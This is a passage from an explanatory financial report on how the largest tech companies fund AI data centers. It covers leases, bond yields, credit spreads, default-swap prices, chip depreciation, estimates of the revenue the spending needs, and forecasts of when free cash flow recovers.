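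Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| | Amount | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Leases yet to start | $1.14 trillion | Every year once the building opens |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | As suppliers deliver |
| Guarantees | $115 billion | Only if another company fails or a building loses value |

The purchase contracts are the least like debt, because the company receives chips, power or other goods for its money. Some of them are next year's capital spending. Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts includes payments for content, which has little to do with data centers. The same chips may also count twice, once in a hyperscaler's order to Nvidia and again in Nvidia's orders to its suppliers. The guarantees are small by comparison, although the $105 billion Nvidia promised after the date of these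 filings would bring them to $220 billion.

The leases matter most because the companies owe the rent whether or not customers want the computing. If the ratio of present value to total rent in Larkfield's lease is typical, $1.14 trillion of future rent is worth about $740 billion today. Adding that to the seven companies' recorded debt would almost double it.

The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including recorded debt. The Fed's figures add up to roughly $3.9 trillion, but they also cover two chipmakers. Both totals are the most the companies could have to pay, not forecasts of losses.

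Some obligations may not be counted in any total. Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, said in October that hyperscalers sometimes effectively guarantee large developments or back smaller AI companies without disclosing it. S&P had no estimate of the amount, according to EconoTimes. Habib saw no need to change the companies' ratings at that point and named disappointing profits as the main risk to them.

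In a downturn, the hyperscalers' hidden commitments would also make them bear some of the losses that creditors would otherwise take. The Fed found that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to tech companies, data center developers and related borrowers, while high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold much of the riskier debt. Barr warned that investors sell more heavily in a panic when they can't tell where the risk lies.

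John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August that he was "not as worried" about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were doing it (The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026)). A November paper from the St. Louis Fed gives some support to both his view and the more worried one. It found that data center builders' investment had nearly caught up with their operating cash flow and that they were relying more on debt, while chipmakers still paid for expansion themselves (EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026)).

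### Debt, EBITDA and chips that wear out

Brill's comparison of debt and EBITDA is the best argument that the hyperscalers can afford their borrowing. The $323 billion increase in their yearly EBITDA since the end of 2024 would pay off the $365 billion of new debt in just over a year if the companies spent it on nothing else.

EBITDA leaves out depreciation, which matters more for a company that has to replace its chips every five or six years than for one whose assets last for decades. Larkfield's data center cost $100 million and brings in $22 million a year before depreciation. A warehouse company with the same figures would have the same EBITDA. If each borrowed $60 million, each would owe 2.7 times its yearly EBITDA, and a lender who looked only at that ratio would treat them alike.

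| Over five years | Data center | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | $110 million | $110 million |
| New equipment to stay in business | $75 million | $0 |
| Interest | $18 million | $18 million |
| Cash left | $17 million | $92 million |

The warehouse company can repay its $60 million from what is left, but Larkfield can't do so from the data center alone. It has to use cash from its website business, borrow again or let the data center close when the chips wear out.

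The cost of replacing equipment is also large enough at the hyperscalers to change Brill's comparison of EBITDA growth with debt. They will have spent at least $1.2 trillion in 2025 and 2026 together. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus. If that share applied to all of the spending, the equipment would cost $800 billion, and replacing it every five to six years would cost $130 billion to $160 billion a year. That is 40% to 50% of the EBITDA growth in Brill's comparison.

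This estimate is rough and in some ways harsh. Part of the money went to warehouses, robots and other long-lived assets, and many of the data centers had not opened by the fall of 2026, so EBITDA did not yet include their revenue. Chips may also last longer than six years or cost less to replace. Still, a lender should look at what remains after a hyperscaler replaces its equipment.

Brill's debt figure also excludes data center leases that have not yet started. When they start, the companies will record new lease liabilities, and under US accounting rules the rent on operating leases reduces EBITDA each year.

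## What lenders charge: bond yields, credit spreads and ratings

Brill's comparison of debt and EBITDA is one investor's view of whether the hyperscalers can carry their debts, while bond prices combine the views of thousands of lenders. In one week in the fall of 2026, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle each sold notes due in 2046. Microsoft agreed to pay 6.15% a year, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%.

At those rates, borrowing $1 billion costs Microsoft $61.5 million a year and Oracle $86.5 million. Over 20 years the difference comes to $500 million, half the amount borrowed.

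Moltzen links the three coupons to the companies' SEC filings. *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (EconoTimes, 2026), which reports Oracle's pricing announcement, also gives the 8.65% coupon. The other two look right because each falls between the coupons on the same company's shorter and longer notes.

### The bond sales of late October and early November

| | Terms set | Amount | Due | Coupons |
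|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 29 | $25 billion | 2028 to 2066 | 5.20% for 5 years, 6.25% for 30 |
| Oracle | November 2 | $10 billion | 2029 to 2046 | 7.00% to 8.65% |
| Meta | November 3 | $15 billion | 2031 to 2056 | 5.85% to 7.5% |
| Meta | November 4 | €9 billion | 2031 to 2065 | 4.3% to 6.4% |

*Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) gives Microsoft's coupons. *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (Reuters, 2026) gives the coupons on Meta's shorter-dated dollar bonds, and *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) gives Meta's highest dollar coupon and the terms of the euro sale.

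The three dollar sales account for all of the $50 billion that Moltzen counted for the period, so Alphabet must have borrowed in euros. Moltzen's euro total leaves about €6 billion for Alphabet.

Microsoft had not sold investment-grade bonds in the United States for more than nine years. It also had less need to sell them than the other hyperscalers because it expected its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). S&P's forecast of negative free cash flow at all five hyperscalers covers a different period and may count leases differently.

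Meta's euro coupons are lower than its dollar coupons mainly because interest rates are lower in Europe. Its notes due in 2031 pay 4.3% in euros and 5.85% in dollars. Meta earns much of its revenue in dollars, so it either accepts the risk that the euro will rise against the dollar or pays a bank to hedge it, which cancels most of the apparent saving.

### Government yields and credit spreads

Microsoft's five-year notes paid 45 basis points more than government bonds, Atkins reports, so five-year government bonds yielded about 4.75%. The 30-year notes from Microsoft and Meta both imply a government yield of about 5.3%, so rates in general barely moved between the two sales. Because 20-year government bonds usually yield about as much as 30-year ones, the table uses 5.3% for the notes due in 2046.

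| | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P rating | AAA | AA− | BBB− |
| Coupon, due 2031 | 5.20% | 5.85% | 7.45% |
| Government yield | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Credit spread | 0.45% | 1.10% | 2.70% |
| Coupon, due 2046 | 6.15% | 7.35% | 8.65% |
| Government yield | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Credit spread | 0.85% | 2.05% | 3.35% |

AAA is the highest rating and BBB− is the lowest that still counts as investment grade. Spreads follow the ratings but also depend on the length of the loan. Meta's spread is almost a full percentage point higher on 20-year debt than on five-year debt, while Microsoft's is only 0.4 points higher. Lenders evidently worry little about Meta's advertising business over the next five years and more about what Meta will owe and earn by the 2040s. AI chips bought with the money will have worn out by about 2032, but Meta will owe interest on the 20-year notes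 for another 14 years.

### How much of the increase comes from the borrower

Meta's $30 billion bond sale in October 2025 included 20-year notes with a coupon of 5.5%, when government bonds of that length yielded roughly 4.65%.

| Meta's 20-year notes | October 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government yield | 4.65% | 5.3% | 0.65 points |
| Credit spread | 0.85% | 2.05% | 1.2 points |
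| Coupon | 5.5% | 7.35% | 1.85 points |

About a third of the increase comes from general interest rates and two thirds from lenders' terms for Meta. Most of the Meta-specific increase is recent. In November, Meta's 30-year notes paid 2.2 points more than government bonds, a spread almost 0.9 points wider than on the bonds it sold in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026).

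Microsoft's borrowing costs have risen entirely because general interest rates have risen. Its 10-year notes issued in January 2017 paid 3.3%, and those issued in October 2026 pay 5.55%. Over that time, the government yield rose by about 2.45 points, and Microsoft's spread fell from 85 basis points to 65.

Meta's extra 1.2 points reflect more than the chance that it will fail to repay. Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company, so a company that keeps selling bonds has to pay more to attract new buyers. Li Chang of S&P told 徐 that hyperscalers' spreads widened between September 2025 and July 2026 as they sold more bonds, though investors were also watching the companies' rising debt and complicated financing.

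Whatever the cause, Meta pays the whole rate, which has risen by nearly two percentage points in a year. In the earlier example, a two-point increase deepened Larkfield's loss.

### Order books and new-issue concessions

A company usually has to sell new bonds at a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds, or buyers would have no reason to choose the new ones. Traders call the difference a new-issue concession. If Larkfield's old bonds yield 8% and it sells another $60 million at 8.15%, the concession is 15 basis points and costs Larkfield $90,000 a year.

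Microsoft's own concession was at most roughly 21 basis points. In the week of the sale, its new bonds due in 2056 paid 95 basis points over government bonds, while its old bonds due in 2057 traded at 74. Part of the difference comes from the old bonds' low price. Their coupon is only 4.5%, so they sell for less than $800 per $1,000 of face value, and some buyers accept a lower yield on such bonds because they could claim the full $1,000 if Microsoft defaulted.

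Banks normally open a bond sale by offering a generous yield, then lower it as orders arrive. They first offered Meta's 30-year notes at 2.5 percentage points over government bond yields and settled on 2.2. The reduction shows that there were plenty of buyers, but the final yield could still have included a large concession to them.

Investors ordered $58 billion of the bonds in that sale, almost four times the amount available. In April they had ordered a similar multiple, $96 billion in a $25 billion sale. Demand kept pace with supply only because Meta paid a much wider spread. Investors ordered more than four times the amount on offer in Microsoft's sale and almost six times in Meta's euro sale (Söderlund, 2026, *Storslam för Microsoft*).

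Order books exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive a quarter of what they ask for will ask for more than they want. Meta drew a record €53 billion of orders but still borrowed on worse terms than its closest rival, Alphabet. The title of Ehsan (2026), *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, gives the difference. The ratio probably refers to credit spreads, since Meta's whole 20-year dollar coupon is only 1.2 times that of top-rated Microsoft.

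### The price of insurance against default

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a bond. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of Larkfield's bonds and pays a bank 3% of that each year, or $300,000, for five years of protection. If Larkfield defaults and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the bank pays the fund the missing $6 million. The price of protection rises when default looks more likely.

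In late October, credit default swaps, which insure against default, cost 1.16% a year for Meta's debt and about 2.75% for Oracle's, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Both are close to the spreads on the companies' five-year notes, as expected, because swap sellers and bondholders take the same default risk.

Standard swaps combine a fixed yearly fee with a payment at the start. Moltzen reports these end-of-November prices for insuring $10 million of debt for five years.

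| | At the start | Each year | Total over five years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $2.3 million | $500,000 | $4.8 million | 9.6% |
| Oracle | $1 million | $100,000 | $1.5 million | 3.0% |
| Nvidia | $156,000 | $100,000 | $656,000 | 1.3% |

The simple average slightly understates Oracle's price, because the buyer pays two thirds of the total upfront. Even this understated figure of 3.0% is higher than the price in October. The price has risen sixfold in a little over two years. In July 2024, a buyer of protection on Oracle's debt received $260,000 at the start and paid $100,000 a year, which averages about 0.5%.

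A seller who charges $1.5 million in total and would lose $6 million in a default breaks even if Oracle has a one in four chance of defaulting within five years. The real chance is probably much lower, because sellers want a profit for taking a risk that could ruin them, and some buyers may use Oracle's swaps to protect themselves against trouble in AI generally. In the past, only a few percent of companies with Oracle's rating have defaulted within five years. CoreWeave is rated below investment grade, and its swap price implies a chance of default well above one in two. Its bonds fell sharply in October as investors worried about its growing debts.

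### S&P's new outlook for Meta

On October 30, S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA− rating from stable to negative. A negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating within about two years, as IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) explains. A one-step cut would still leave Meta well within investment grade.

S&P revised Meta's outlook to negative mainly because it no longer expected the company to restrain its spending. It forecast that Meta's capital spending would be $140 billion in 2026 and more than $225 billion in 2027. It also considered Meta less able than its peers to make money from AI, and couldn't tell when AI revenue would exceed the rising costs. Meta disagreed and pointed to large opportunities for new products, according to Tuoi Tre News' *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026).

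S&P expects Meta to spend $39 billion more than it brings in during 2026 and $71 billion more in 2027, with shortfalls possibly continuing past 2028. The 2026 figure is hard to reconcile with Meta's accounts. Its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, its first negative quarter in more than a decade. S&P probably counts some leased equipment as spending.

Leases also raise S&P's measure of leverage, the ratio of debt to yearly earnings. Meta's leverage was 0.1 in 2025 and could pass 1.0, S&P's limit for an AA− rating, as early as 2027. A company therefore gains less than it might hope from keeping data centers off its balance sheet, at least with lenders who follow S&P.

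Days later, Moody's gave Meta's new bonds its equivalent of AA− and said it expected the company to keep holding more cash than debt. Meta can do that while spending heavily only if someone else supplies the money, and shareholders are the obvious source. Meta's plans to sell new shares total $97.5 billion, of which it had sold $37.5 billion by mid-November.

Oracle has less room for error because S&P cut its rating to BBB− earlier in 2026. One more cut would take it below investment grade, and many funds could then no longer buy its bonds. Oracle promised in October to raise no more than $20 billion from new shares and debt in its financial years 2027 to 2030, not counting refinancing. It expects supplier credit, customer-provided equipment and advance payments to cover much of the rest of its funding needs. These arrangements reduce its need to sell bonds, but Oracle will still owe goods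 or money to its suppliers and customers.

### Warsh's warning and the path of interest rates

The Federal Reserve held its main short-term rate at 3.75% to 4% on October 28. At the press conference, its chair, Kevin Warsh, rejected the idea that AI investors expect such high returns that borrowing costs hardly matter to them. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he said, and cited wider credit spreads on some assets as a sign that investors were choosing more carefully (Estrada (2026), in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors*).

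Whether he is right depends on the project. A company that expected a data center to earn 30% a year would build it whether its lenders asked for 6% or 8%. Larkfield's data center earns 6.4%, so a small change in rates determines whether projects like it go ahead. Higher rates should therefore stop the data centers with the weakest prospects first, which may be what Warsh wants.

In the fall of 2026, forecasters disagreed about where interest rates were heading. The Fed was due to consider another increase in the second week of December, and Torsten Slok expected it to raise rates further than investors thought. Julius Bendikas of the consulting firm Marsh told Estrada that he saw no need to hurry and that government yields had room to fall. Mark Zandi of Moody's warned that if rates stayed where they were or rose for more than one or two quarters, AI could be the first part of the economy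 to get into trouble.

AI borrowing may be one reason rates are high. When hyperscalers seek to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars more, they compete with governments, home buyers and other companies for the same savings, and rates rise until some of those borrowers drop out or people save more. Construction also increases demand for workers, power and equipment, which pushes up prices and gives the Fed a reason to raise rates. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi quoted by 董, said that central banks were beginning to recognize upward pressure from AI on the neutral rate, the level that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

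The size of the effect is uncertain. Although cloud companies and data center developers sell only a small part of the world's bonds, they accounted for about a third of the increase in 2026. But Li told 徐 that bond sales by nonfinancial companies outside high tech still grew by about 7%, and that the US government's September auctions of long-term bonds attracted strong demand. Neither would be likely if AI companies were pushing other borrowers out of the market. Large government deficits and high energy prices also help explain why the yield on 10-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007.

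If Chua is right, attributing one third of the increase in Meta's coupon to general rates and two thirds to Meta itself understates AI's part, because the construction boom also caused some of the rise in the government yield. The boom would then be raising interest costs for every borrower.

### The fall in AI shares on November 5

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by tech companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web. Investors had been nervous for two weeks, selling Meta's shares and then Alphabet's after both companies reported negative free cash flow. Disappointing news from Amazon and the chipmaker Intel followed on October 29, and Microsoft's new bonds fell slightly the next morning.

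The hyperscalers could still borrow in the bond market after the fall. Meta had agreed the terms of its euro bonds the day before the fall and received the money on November 12. Alphabet borrowed in Canada a week later. The clearest sign of strain in debt prices is the higher cost of insuring Oracle's debt, though some of that increase may have other causes.

Lower share prices do more damage to companies that plan to sell shares. On the trading day before Oracle's sale of November 2, its shares closed at $130.67. At that price, it could have raised $10 billion by selling about 77 million shares. To find enough buyers, it lowered the price to $116 and sold 86 million, so existing shareholders gave up a larger part of the company for the same money. Meta still has up to $60 billion of shares to sell and faces the same problem on a larger scale, and debt will become more attractive to it as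 its share price falls.

### Why the wider bond market stayed calm

Brill reports that the average spread on American investment-grade bonds was still in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November. Goldman Sachs analysts cited by 徐 said spreads were close to their lowest since 2000, both for tech companies and for the whole market. The analysts raised their forecast for hyperscaler borrowing, and argued that the companies have plenty of room to borrow because ratings as high as theirs are rare.

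The market's average spread can hide large differences between companies, as the average did for the profits of the S&P 493. If the hyperscalers' bonds made up 5% of the market and their spreads widened by a full percentage point, the average would rise by only five basis points. Meta has a higher rating than most companies in the market, yet its seven-year notes pay roughly 140 basis points over government bonds, so lenders are treating Meta as a weaker borrower than its rating implies.

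High government yields also help keep spreads narrow. A pension fund that needs to earn 6% can now get it from ordinary corporate bonds, and it may not care how much of that is compensation for risk. Brill notes that investment-grade yields are higher than they were for about 80% of the past decade, which supports demand from buyers who focus on total yield. If government yields fell, some of those buyers might ask for wider spreads.

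Some lenders have become stricter in ways that credit spreads don't show. Brill describes investors asking for faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and preferring data centers that are already finished. Weaker projects also pay more to borrow. Even investment-grade bonds that developers sell to finance a single data center have yielded up to 7.2%.

### Interest as a share of cash flow

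Meta owes bondholders about $109 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*. If its bonds pay 5.5% on average, a reasonable guess because older ones have lower coupons, Meta pays about $6 billion a year in interest. Rijo puts the annual interest on the euro bonds at €479 million.

Meta's operating cash flow is about $28 billion a quarter, or $112 billion a year, judging from its small cash shortfall and the earlier estimate that it spent nearly $30 billion. Interest equals a little over 5% of that cash flow, compared with 9% at Larkfield.

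Much higher rates alone would not make the interest burden dangerous for Meta or Amazon. If every bond Meta has sold paid 7.5%, interest would take about 7% of its operating cash flow. If all $99 billion of the bonds Amazon sold in 2026 paid Oracle's 8.65%, interest on them would take about 5% of its operating cash flow.

Old bonds with low coupons delay the effect of higher rates. In February 2027, Microsoft must repay $4 billion it borrowed for ten years at 3.3%. Replacing it with new 10-year notes at 5.55% would cost an extra $90 million a year, a trivial amount for Microsoft. Even if the hyperscalers paid five percentage points more to replace all of their roughly $15 billion of bonds due in 2027, they would owe only about $750 million more a year. New borrowing adds far more interest. At 6%, the roughly $300 billion of bonds that the five companies sold in 2026 costs $18 billion a year.

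The interest burden also grows with each year of negative free cash flow. S&P forecasts that Meta's shortfalls for 2026 and 2027 will total $110 billion. If Meta borrowed all of that at 7%, its annual interest would more than double to nearly $14 billion, or 12% of its current operating cash flow. Share sales will cover part of the gap, and Meta's cash flow may grow.

### What bond prices leave out

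Microsoft can repay its lenders from its sales of office software, so investors can learn almost nothing about the return on its data centers from the spread of 45 basis points on its five-year notes.

Oracle's bonds are more informative because its ability to repay depends more on AI. CoreWeave's are more informative still because the company does little besides rent out AI computing. The prices of both have fallen. Lenders think there is a substantial risk that AI customers will fail to pay, or that the companies will run out of cash before those customers pay.

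Bond prices also reflect little of AI's potential upside. If AI turns out to be enormously profitable, Meta's lenders will receive 7.35% a year and their money back, the same as if AI only just paid for itself. But they could lose money if AI fails badly, so they may worry about spending that a shareholder would gladly accept. They may also be content with spending that hurts shareholders, as Larkfield's lenders are.

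Lenders and shareholders can draw opposite conclusions from the same decision. When Meta sells new shares, its bonds become safer, but its existing shareholders have to share whatever Meta earns from AI with more owners.

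## How much revenue the spending needs, and when forecasters expect it

Meta can pay its lenders from advertising revenue, whatever its data centers earn. But a data center is worth building only if it earns back its cost, plus the return investors require, before its chips stop being useful.

### The yearly payment on a $100 billion data center

Suppose Larkfield builds a data center a thousand times larger than before, for $100 billion. By the industry's rule of thumb, $75 billion goes on equipment and $25 billion on the building. The consulting firm Bain expects data centers under development, which draw one to two gigawatts of power, to cost $40 billion to $80 billion each, and the largest in 2030 to cost $200 billion, according to *Here's how AI could pay for itself* (Kobie, 2026).

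Let C be the cost of an asset, r the yearly return investors require, n the number of years the asset stays useful, and P the payment it must bring in at the end of each year. The payments recover the cost if their value today equals C:

C = P/(1 + r) + P/(1 + r)² + … + P/(1 + r)ⁿ

Multiplying both sides by 1 + r brings every payment one year closer:

C(1 + r) = P + P/(1 + r) + … + P/(1 + r)ⁿ⁻¹

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves C × r = P − P(1 + r)⁻ⁿ, so

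P = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. At 6.15%, the coupon on Microsoft's 20-year notes, equipment that lasts five years must bring in $17.9 billion a year. In the first year, $4.6 billion of that is the investors' return and $13.3 billion recovers part of the equipment's cost. The building, which lasts 30 years, must bring in another $1.8 billion a year, for a total of $19.7 billion.

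Larkfield also has to pay for electricity and staff, which would cost $11 billion a year at the same rate as in its smaller data center.

| Chip life | Required return | Yearly payment | Revenue needed, with running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.15% (Microsoft's coupon) | $19.7 billion | $30.7 billion |
| 5 years | 8.65% (Oracle's coupon) | $21.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | $22.4 billion | $33.4 billion |
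| 3 years | 6.15% | $30.0 billion | $41.0 billion |

Shortening the chips' life from five years to three costs Larkfield about six times as much as paying Oracle's rate instead of Microsoft's. Investors earn a return only on the money not yet repaid, which shrinks every year, but Larkfield has to recover the whole $75 billion before the chips wear out. Before any return, that takes $15 billion a year if the chips last five years and $25 billion a year if they last three. With five-year chips, the required return would have to rise to almost 20% to cost Larkfield as much as losing those two years.

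Two assumptions keep the yearly payments in the table low. Most rows use bond coupons, which are usually lower than a company's cost of capital. The formula also assumes that the first payment arrives a year after Larkfield spends the money. If construction takes a year, the yearly payment in the top row rises by 6.15%, to $20.9 billion.

### How long AI chips stay useful

AI chips seldom fail within three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch, and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Many of the individual chips were younger, since cloud companies keep installing a model after launch.

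Data on breakdowns support the same conclusion. At a research computing center in Illinois, operators replaced 0.36% of their A100 chips a year and 0.82% of their newer H100s. The 9% annual failure rate often cited in this debate comes from a misreading of a Meta paper that counted interruptions to a training job, most of which needed only a restart. However, the Illinois H100 data cover only 146 days, so they can't show how reliable the chip will be in its fifth year.

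A working chip can still become a poor investment if its rent falls. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but by October 2025 the hourly price on one-year contracts had dropped to $1.70. Computing capacity then became scarce, and the contract price rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Rents for the older A100 fell by about 18% a year over six years.

Zeoli follows an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the servers and network. Rented out 70% of the time, with running costs of $0.40 an hour, it earned $32,500 in the first year and $17,800 in the second. It had paid for itself within two years. (Those running costs come to about 6% of the purchase price a year, so Larkfield's 11% may be too high, and the revenue figures in the table with it.)

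A later buyer might do much worse. If the same $40,000 of hardware rented for $2.35 an hour at first and the rate then fell by 18% a year, it would earn about $12,000 in the first year and less than $3,000 in the sixth. At a required return of 6.15%, those six years of earnings would be worth only about $35,000 on the day of purchase, so the owner would lose money even if the hardware never failed.

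The A100 still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, well above its running costs, and CoreWeave has some under contract until 2029. This is good evidence that a six-year life is realistic while computing is scarce, but weaker evidence of what old chips would earn if hyperscalers built too many new ones.

### The dispute over depreciation

Depreciation changes the profit a company reports, but not the cash its chips bring in. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the large tech companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He estimates that this will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

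Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that even if a company's old chips still work and it depreciates them correctly, it may not earn its cost of capital on them. It may also have to buy new chips to keep up with rivals while the old ones still run well.

Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to charging the same amount every year. Straight-line depreciation on his $40,000 of hardware is $6,667 a year, or 21% of the cash it earns in the first year and 56% in the sixth. A schedule that followed the rent would charge the same total, but with $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the last. Straight-line depreciation makes new chips look more profitable than old ones.

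Straight-line depreciation makes a fast-growing company look more profitable, because most of its chips are new. Zeoli calculates that this depreciation equals 29% of the cash earned by a fleet of chips that grows 75% a year, and 40% once the fleet stops growing. Hyperscalers' reported margins could therefore fall when construction slows, even if every customer keeps paying.

According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), lenders to CoreWeave have accepted straight-line depreciation over six years but don't count on any resale value at the end. Loans secured on AI chips usually require repayment within three to five years, before the chips' value in the sixth year is known.

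### Estimates of the revenue needed

In June 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated that AI needed $600 billion a year in revenue. He started from $150 billion of yearly Nvidia sales, doubled it to cover the rest of the data center, and doubled it again to leave the companies renting the computers a 50% margin. Hyperscalers' spending has since more than tripled, so his estimate is now largely out of date.

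Later estimates of the revenue needed range from JPMorgan's $650 billion a year (Aliaga, 2026, *How is AI being monetized?*) to Bain's latest figure of $6 trillion a year by 2031 (Dina, 2026, *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*). A year earlier, Bain had put the new revenue needed at $2 trillion (Bain, 2025, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend*). Columbia Business School estimates the mature revenue need for U.S. AI capacity at $3.55 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*).

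| | Yearly revenue needed | Investment it has to support |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $650 billion | More than $5 trillion worldwide through 2030 |
| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion by 2030 | $500 billion a year |
| Columbia | $3.55 trillion | Nearly $9 trillion in the United States, 2025 to 2032 |
| Bain, 2026 | $6 trillion by 2031 | $1.5 trillion a year |

JPMorgan estimates that giving investors a 10% return forever would take $650 billion of revenue a year. On $5 trillion of investment, the return alone is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion for all other costs. If three quarters of the investment went on equipment that lasts five years, replacing it would cost $750 billion a year. The estimate therefore looks much too low, unless JPMorgan counts replacements separately.

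In Columbia's model, each dollar invested must bring in 39 cents of revenue a year. Larkfield's range is 31 to 41 cents, depending on chip life and the required return.

Bain uses a simpler method, which assumes that capital spending should be about 25% of revenue, as has been typical of cloud companies. It therefore multiplies planned spending by four to estimate the revenue needed. That estimate tripled in a year because Bain's forecast of spending tripled. But a company can spend more than 25% and still earn a good return. The five hyperscalers were on course to put 38% of their revenue into capital spending in 2026, according to FI Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). At that ratio, Bain's estimate of $6 trillion would be about $4 trillion.

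Bain expects existing kinds of AI products to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031, mostly from businesses. That leaves a gap of at least $4.2 trillion. Bain suggests that chatbots with advertising could bring in up to about $200 billion, self-driving vehicles and industrial automation $400 billion, and robots and simulations $900 billion. These total $1.5 trillion, so the other $2.7 trillion would have to come from products that mostly don't exist yet, such as drugs discovered by AI.

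Larkfield's figures give a smaller gap. Analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend about $5.4 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. At 31 to 33 cents of annual revenue for each dollar spent, their data centers would need $1.7 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. If all of that revenue came through developers that pass on 60 cents of each dollar they receive, as in the accounting firm example, final users would have to pay about $3 trillion a year. That is half of Bain's figure, though Bain also counts spending by other companies.

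OpenAI and Anthropic were collecting about $130 billion a year in the fall of 2026. To reach $3 trillion in five years, that revenue would have to grow 87% a year. Anthropic has grown much faster than that, but from a small base, and few companies this size have kept up that pace for five years. The hyperscalers' own AI revenue would supply part of the $3 trillion.

Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, equates a similar requirement, $2.5 trillion a year, to the pay of 25 million people at $100,000 each. If AI companies keep only a tenth of the value they create, their products would have to do the work of 250 million people. If customers pay $20,000 for a tool that does one employee's job, the figure is 125 million, or nearly 80% of all American jobs. The calculation shows how much depends on the price customers will pay, but it isn't a forecast of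 job losses, because AI companies sell worldwide and can also earn money from work that nobody did before.

Gartner, a research firm, instead adds up revenue over several years. It calculates that data centers need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion (Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Stopping the count in 2030 leaves out most of the revenue from data centers that open in 2029.

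### When forecasters expect the cash to return

Brill writes that Invesco expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. In June, JPMorgan forecast capital spending above $1.1 trillion and operating cash flow above $900 billion in 2027 (Fortune, 2026), which implies much the same low point.

S&P also expects a recovery in 2029. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings generally assumes a turning point in 2028, when revenue accelerates and spending grows more slowly. It forecasts about $1.3 trillion of capital spending in 2027, but that total includes SpaceX, which has become a large builder of data centers.

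Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the spending. Aliaga put the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 at $533 billion in January, JPMorgan's June forecast was $650 billion, and Vanguard's chart now shows $777 billion. Earlier in 2026, S&P expected spending to reach $1 trillion by 2029 and cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028. By August it had raised its spending forecast and moved the expected recovery to 2029. Adding SpaceX explains only part of the change.

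The forecasts of recovery assume that earnings will grow quickly and that capital spending will stop rising. Brill cites a projection that the hyperscalers' EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, and Vanguard's chart shows that analysts expect capital spending to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year after 2027.

The table below combines these assumptions with JPMorgan's cash flow forecast for 2027 and assumes that operating cash flow grows as fast as EBITDA. That last assumption is a little generous, because interest payments will rise too. The last two columns show what happens if the growth starts two years late but the companies still spend as planned.

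| $ billion | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Operating cash flow, two years late | Free cash flow, two years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,100 | 900 | −200 | 900 | −200 |
| 2028 | 1,200 | 1,170 | −30 | 900 | −300 |
| 2029 | 1,100 | 1,520 | +420 | 900 | −200 |
| 2030 | 1,200 | | | 1,170 | −30 |

With the delay, the hyperscalers have to raise $730 billion from outside their businesses before cash flow recovers, compared with $230 billion without it, and free cash flow stays negative until 2031. Borrowing the extra $500 billion at 6.15% would cost about $31 billion a year in interest.

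The late scenario is harsh because it assumes no growth for two years, even in advertising and retail. If operating cash flow grew by 10% in each of those years, the total shortfall would be about $420 billion, and free cash flow would turn positive in 2030.

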